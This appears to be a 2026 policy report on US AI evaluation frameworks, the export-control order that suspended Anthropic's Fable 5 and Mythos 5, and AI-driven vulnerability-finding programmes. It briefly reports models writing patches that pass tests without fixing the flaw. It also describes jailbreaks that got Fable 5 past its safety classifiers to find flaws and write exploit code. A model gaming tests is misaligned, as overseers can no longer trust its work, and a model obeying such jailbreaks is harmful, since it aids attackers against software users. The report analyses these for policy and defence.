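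In mid-September the science office released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The pages showed little more than that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government over the documents.

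On 30 October ONCD refused to release any of the 30 records that it had found for the four agencies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the contents of the accompanying index, in which the government had to describe each record and justify withholding it:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" with the date 31 July;
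- the seven-page draft order of 24 May, which the government offered as its record on the legal authority for the framework;
- 28 messages to AI labs, 46 pages in all, about the trusted partners that the government had cleared.

The index confirms that a written framework exists and that officials finished it a day before the deadline. It also shows how developers and the government select partners together. The government said it withheld the 28 messages partly because it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. So the developer proposes customers, and the government replies with the ones it has cleared.

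The government has a good case for keeping those names secret. A list of banks and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest foreign spies, and the AI companies' customer lists are commercially sensitive. But complete secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. The government could reduce the concern without naming anyone by publishing its criteria and the number of applicants it turns down.

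The government's case for withholding the framework is weaker. One exemption it used protects national security information, but only if the government has properly classified it. In August, an official had defended keeping the framework private with a remark about "unclassified" things. That remark is hard to reconcile with the exemption, though the government may have classified the document since then, or the official may have spoken carelessly. Another exemption protects internal deliberation, which normally means discussion before a decision, but officials had already called the framework complete and shown it to more than a dozen companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and told the Daily Signal that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

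Some parts of the text may deserve protection, such as details of where the government stores models. The government said it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments in the documents it examined.

### What is known about later models

Since GPT-5.6, the leading American developers have released several more capable models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later in the autumn. The government has not published a list of the models it has reviewed, so the best evidence of whether it reviewed these is indirect.

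The most recent of the 28 messages in the index is dated 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners for early access to at least one covered model almost seven weeks after they finished the framework. The partner stage therefore did not end with GPT-5.6. Given the dates, some of the messages could well concern GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, but the summary of the index does not name any models. ONCD's search probably ended soon after Protect Democracy narrowed its request on 15 September, so the absence of later messages is not evidence that Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2 avoided review.

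Google had already shown some willingness to take part. It gave the government a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it, according to Forlini, whose article appeared on the day of the August meeting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have testing agreements with CAISI, so government testers could have received any of the four later models outside the new framework. Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which makes it even harder to tell which process a company used when it mentions "government testing".

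To show that a model had gone through the section 3 process, a developer or the government would have to disclose that the NSA had found the model to be covered, when officials got access, and when the trusted partners got access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed only the request and the date the partners started. The government has published less than that about every model.

The White House has added another voluntary arrangement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment emphasises independent audits and companies' internal controls. An audit can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, including after a model is on sale, but it doesn't give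 officials and selected defenders time with a model before attackers have it, as the early-access framework is supposed to do.

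## Can the US government withdraw a model already released?

In practice, the government can withdraw a released model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The department's legal power to do this is much less clear. Export law developed to control things that people can hand over, such as chips, blueprints and source code, and someone who types a question into a hosted model receives none of them. Commerce withdrew the order before any court ruled on it.

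### What officials knew before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had no such protection against hacking requests, and Anthropic gave it only to its partners in Project Glasswing, "in collaboration with the US government".

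Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials several times about the 9 June launch date and they had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

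Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the other side's account, in which the release came with a condition. According to multiple sources, officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for EO 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. The two accounts are compatible, because officials may have had no objection to the launch and still expected the company to act fast if something went wrong.

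The model's safeguards were likely to fail in some way. In its launch announcement, Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial round of testing. The company was relying on making such jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them.

Trust was also low by then. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the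 jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is uncertain how far Amazon volunteered the information. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

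On Friday officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. The two sides disagree about most of what happened in between. The administration's version below comes from David Sacks and unnamed officials, and the company's comes from its own statement and unnamed people close to it.

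| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Officials spent hours asking the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort | The government first called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down |
| Evidence | A trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | Officials gave only verbal evidence, and the letter had no specifics |
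| Response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5 | The company never refused to fix anything |
| Availability | The company claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

Some of these claims conflict less than they appear to. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, so officials could have set a 90-minute deadline and also spent hours in talks. People close to Anthropic acknowledge that it used those talks to argue that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Officials may well have taken this as a refusal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing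 as isolated".

Semafor reported that the government also believed a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the outlet could not establish the basis for that belief. Nolan notes that Anthropic told Semafor the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

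Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Administration officials described a far more serious problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the underlying model's full hacking abilities.

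Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence on this question. It shows that the flaws described in Amazon's report were within reach of weaker models, a result Anthropic had good reason to want, but it doesn't show what the same jailbreak would have produced against a harder target. Anthropic says it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak got some of these requests through without unlocking the model's dangerous abilities.

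The government's own assessment is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or officials may have been more worried about the model than about its filters, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation.

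### How Anthropic got permission back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and on Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

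On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the main worry was who might be using the model, because officials could check a list of companies that run critical infrastructure but not the general public.

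Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had made a series of promises and, with the government's help, trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also causes Fable 5 to reject more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and a large amount of computing power.

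It is unclear which of these satisfied the government. If CAISI really thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the new classifier can't have improved safety much, and the promises about future releases may have mattered more.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. Its proposal scores each one on four things:

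- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can already do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first of these. Both sides could have argued more usefully on 12 June about a score on a shared scale than about whether the problem was "serious". But developers benefit from low scores, so the scale would work better if someone else applied it.

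### The powers that Lutnick used

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS usually creates a new control by publishing a rule. An "is informed" letter is quicker because BIS sends it privately to one company and it takes effect immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter applied to every foreign national in the world, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

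Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two sources of authority Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other source, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the 2018 act on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows "interim controls" on them, such as informing a person that a licence is required. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

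Neither section fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. Section 4817 requires the department to follow an interagency and public notice process before it treats something as an emerging technology. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had done so. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters don't need one. That may be true of letters under section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how Fable 5 became an emerging technology under section 4817.

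### An engineer in San Francisco types a prompt

The deemed export rule applies when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the rule.

Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer living in San Francisco on a work visa ask Fable 5 to explain an error in her company's payroll software. The model would run in a data centre and send text back to her screen. Anthropic needed no licence if the same prompt came from a US citizen or a Canadian with a green card. The engineer might not know that she was using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that their internal tools could be passing foreign employees' requests to the model automatically.

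For this to be a deemed export, Anthropic must have released some technology to the engineer. The most obvious candidate is the model's weights, which would let her run her own copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the item that export law most clearly covers, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights would apply to foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly, but not to the engineer. It might also bar some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

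Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic released the technology simply by letting the engineer use it. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access alone is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. The engineer sees the model's answer but not its weights, source code or design.

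The department's earlier advice also favours her. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. This suggests that members thought BIS did not already have that power.

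A third possibility is that the model's answer contains the technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If the engineer had asked for help building a controlled hacking tool and Fable 5 had given it, the answer might count. A separate Just Security article argues that frontier models can probably generate such controlled information, though the rules assume one-off transfers between parties who know each other. This theory is more promising for the government, but it makes the engineer's payroll question irrelevant to export law. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves, without mentioning particular outputs or naming the controlled items they might help someone build.

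### The case for the order

Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's position persuasive. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* Loveless argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. A bank or hospital may not recover from an attack while officials and engineers are still arguing about a report as easily as a company can recover from losing a product for 18 days.

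The fear was also plausible. Anthropic had said publicly that models of this class could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said Anthropic had written the legal justification itself and "called it a brand". Mayer Brown, which is sceptical of the order's legal basis, accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some support in the public record.

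The government can also defend the order's breadth, because a ban on users from a few listed countries would be easy to get around. A Chinese intelligence officer would not sign up from Beijing under his own name. But he could use an American identity as easily as a Canadian one. The order kept him out only because Anthropic couldn't check anyone's nationality and had to block Americans too.

Commerce's best argument on release is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, and it built classifiers into Fable 5 to prevent it. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, giving someone access may amount to slowly handing over the technology.

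The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison from the regulations. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program's source code, which people write and read, can be a deemed export. Giving that person the object code, which a computer runs, is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat one. The distillation argument might apply to a campaign of millions of queries, but it doesn't apply to the engineer in San Francisco.

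The government can argue that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that one chamber passed in 2026, is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and that members may have wanted only to remove doubt. BIS's own opinions are harder to rebut. Commerce is free to change its position, but it reversed 17 years of advice in a private letter that didn't acknowledge the change.

Commerce could therefore probably have controlled the weights, and perhaps some dangerous outputs. Its authority was weakest over ordinary use of the hosted model, and the order's restriction on that use took Fable 5 away from the public. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too doubted that remote use is an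 export.

### What a court could have done

Anthropic did not sue. The only known challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers working from Canada. On 23 June Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and also invoked sanctions law's protection for "informational materials".

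Legion would have had a difficult case despite the weaknesses in the order. Challenges to agency decisions are normally brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision that the agency can't justify. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. A court can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave them, though those claims seldom succeed.

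Legion's best chance was to contest the meaning of "release", because judges routinely interpret legal terms. They would have been much more reluctant to second-guess officials on how dangerous Fable 5 was. Any appeal would have gone to the D.C. Circuit, which in September deferred to the Pentagon over Anthropic's supply chain designation. Legion might also have made a free speech claim, because some courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, but it is uncertain how far that protection extends to a service whose code nobody outside the company can read.

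No judge ruled on the controls. Legion dropped its suit after Commerce lifted them, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an account from Legion's own lawyers. Even a fast ruling might have come too late, because a short-lived order can do most of its damage, and bring most of its concessions, before a judge reviews it. In March Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that pace, a suit filed on the day of the Commerce letter would have produced a ruling on 29 June, one day before the controls ended.

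### A power to block, with rules

Anthropic objected to how the government stopped Fable 5, but not to the government having that power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

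The June order had few of these features. Commerce sent it privately and without specific reasons, and the classified testing process that EO 14409 called for did not exist yet. The order applied only to Anthropic, and an administration official told Axios that other developers' models did not reach Mythos's level. That judgement may be sound, but nobody outside the government could check it, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial less convincing by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

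Anthropic's standard would also have constrained Anthropic. A fair process takes time, and a company that asks for one has to accept that a regulator might hear all the evidence and still keep its model off the market for months. That would be longer than Anthropic's loss of Fable 5 in June, which lasted less than three weeks.

The order made the voluntary process in EO 14409 harder for other developers to refuse. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler in July whether the government could compel an unwilling laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that any company ignoring the process now knows the bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models, S&P Global reported. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the Anthropic letter. But Anthropic had told officials about Fable 5 before the launch and let them test its safeguards, and it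 still had to withdraw the model within three days. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government, according to Nolan. A developer could reasonably conclude from the events of June that it has to brief officials, but that a briefing won't protect it from a similar order.

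## How do companies outside government get early access?

A company outside government gets early access to a powerful model when the developer picks it or accepts its application. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. By October, even regional hospitals and individual researchers could apply for Anthropic's less restricted models. US officials now help decide who gets the least restricted access. Anthropic and its partners have found flaws much faster than software makers can fix them. The federal clearinghouse meant to help with the backlog has published little about its results.

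### Why defenders go first

If criminals and software makers got a new model on the same day, the criminals would often be able to exploit a flaw it found before users were protected. A criminal needs only a working exploit, while the software's maker has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and get it to every user.

A head start helps only if the fixes reach users before attackers get a comparable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

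### What Glasswing members get

Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists the project's launch partners as the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got the model. Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). It expected members to search their own code, test finished programs without looking at the source code, secure devices and stage practice break-ins, according to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Targets Rising Cyber Threats From Advanced AI Models*.

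Members mostly find and fix flaws in their own products. Separately, Anthropic scans open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and reports the flaws to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work in any detail.

Anthropic reported that in the first month, the members found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

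By July the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. That figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and fewer than half of those said how many flaws they had patched. The total is good evidence that the model finds flaws, but it doesn't show how much safer the partners' software became.

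On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security professionals access to models with fewer safeguards. Todd describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, finding and confirming flaws |
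| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised practice break-ins as well, but no ransomware or physical damage |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, telecoms networks and interbank transfers | The fewest blocks |

Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier. Every organisation has to let Anthropic keep data on how it uses the models so that Anthropic can look for misuse. A hospital might hesitate to accept that condition, but Anthropic planned to offer an option without data retention later in the autumn.

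### OpenAI's version

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which applies different safeguards to approved security users than to ordinary customers. In June it also announced Project Daybreak, in which it works with partners to find and fix flaws under the slogan "Patch the Planet". Both are separate from one-off previews like the one for GPT-5.6.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password tested whether models from both companies could do the repairs. They gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious, complex flaws to fix, under the safeguards each company sets for approved security users. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved.

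Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes of attack but left others open, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers picked hard cases and sometimes gave the models incomplete or wrong information, so the models may well do better on simpler bugs. But a company that lets a model write and install patches without an expert checking them is taking a real risk.

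### From a flaw in wolfSSL to an installed patch

wolfSSL is a cryptography library, a package of code that other programs use to protect their connections. Billions of devices rely on it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in how it checks certificates, the digital credentials that show a website is genuine, and built an exploit that could forge them. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate.

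Under Anthropic's usual process, someone at the company or an outside security firm first reproduces a flaw like this one and judges how serious it is. They check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers, who release a patch. wolfSSL's maintainers had released theirs by 22 May.

Anthropic said then that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure understates the repair time because it leaves out the slowest repairs, which were still unfinished. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported.

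A patched library also doesn't protect a device that still runs the old version. A company that built wolfSSL into a router has to put the new version into its own software, test it and send out an update. The router's owner then has to install it. Anthropic counts a vulnerability as patched when the library's maintainers release the fix, and it acknowledges that a release doesn't guarantee wide installation.

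Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If the 90 days start on 1 March and the maintainers release a patch on 15 March, Anthropic would publish around 29 April, which gives users about six weeks to update. Without a patch, it would publish on 30 May. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws.

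Attackers don't have to wait for those details, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch changed. Childs (2026) argues in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* that AI is better at this than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is secret. Users therefore have to install each patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, and there are many patches. Childs counted about 1,090 Microsoft fixes in November, after about 1,400 in October.

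Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source work, which show where flaws pile up. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| The maintainers receive a report | 5,087, including 3,225 sent without an outside check |
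| The maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| The maintainers release a patch | 629 |
| Users install the patch | No figure |

The first long delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw, because six outside firms can't check 38,000 possible flaws quickly. The second comes after maintainers get the report, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. The third comes before users install the patch, and it may be the most dangerous because attackers can already study the fix.

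### How bad is 217?

The best-known criticism of Glasswing comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's count of its 7,349 entries: 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Garrity also complained that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. He called the result "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

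The count is right, but comparing it with 37,966 is misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. By Anthropic's own total, maintainers had patched 629 of those, or about one in eight. In May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or about one in sixteen, according to a copy of the dashboard's text posted by Openwall (2026).

The gap between 629 and 217 probably reflects when Anthropic publishes details. It names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch. So the 4,866 flaws that Garrity counted as reported but not fixed probably include about 400 that maintainers had already patched. The 15 new fixes also look like an undercount. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gave Anthropic's total of patched flaws as 421 in September, so it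 rose by 208 in the same two months.

He also seems to have misread the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. That is less alarming, but many of these duplicates had gone to maintainers, who had to read about the same bug twice. His worry about delay is better supported by 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

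The ledger also omits most of what Glasswing members do. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear there. Companies can also fix their own code more easily, because they don't have to wait for a volunteer maintainer. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning product, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, far more than open-source maintainers had patched.

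Garrity's criticism of quality is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic's headline accuracy figure of 94.2% covers only findings that an outside firm reviewed, and it counts real bugs that the maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

In October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects, but they have to check the results themselves. By early November Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. VulnCheck treats this as evidence against the 94.2% figure, but it also says the reports came from the scanner, whose results outside firms don't check first. The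 curl reports show how much worse reports can be without that check. This matters because Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. That weakens the most dramatic claims about danger. But Anthropic set out to find these flaws before attackers did, and the number would also be low if it succeeded.

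### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

If Anthropic, Google and a bank all scan the same program, its maintainers may get three reports of one flaw. To reduce such duplication, Section 2 of EO 14409 required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse by 2 July. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning, confirm that flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches, "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Federal Register).

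The White House announced the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 14 July. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Defense Department. Reports arrive through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for software flaws. Gold Eagle uses AI to remove duplicates and rank the rest. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center can then work with the software's maker. A senior official said the government would also use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make one, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes.

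There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House (2026) said it was already taking in and prioritising flaws, but gave no numbers. It was also unclear which companies had joined, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. CISA issued a fact sheet on 14 August. In early September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, still described the system as ramping up.

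Security experts disagreed about whether the government should run the vulnerability clearinghouse. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, said that the private sector was already doing a great job and that Congress had given this role to CISA. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had criticised the Fable 5 order, thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if the government ran it well. But she warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts and that a database of unrepaired flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. She also urged the Treasury to record a baseline now, because without one nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

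Government agencies know which industries foreign hackers are trying to enter, and that could help a maintainer with 50 reports choose which to fix first. But companies have to share what they find, and a company that reports an unrepaired flaw may worry about lawsuits or regulators. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a lawyer's warning to banks about this risk. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, called for stronger legal protection in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. The main existing protection, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

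### Hospitals, water and power

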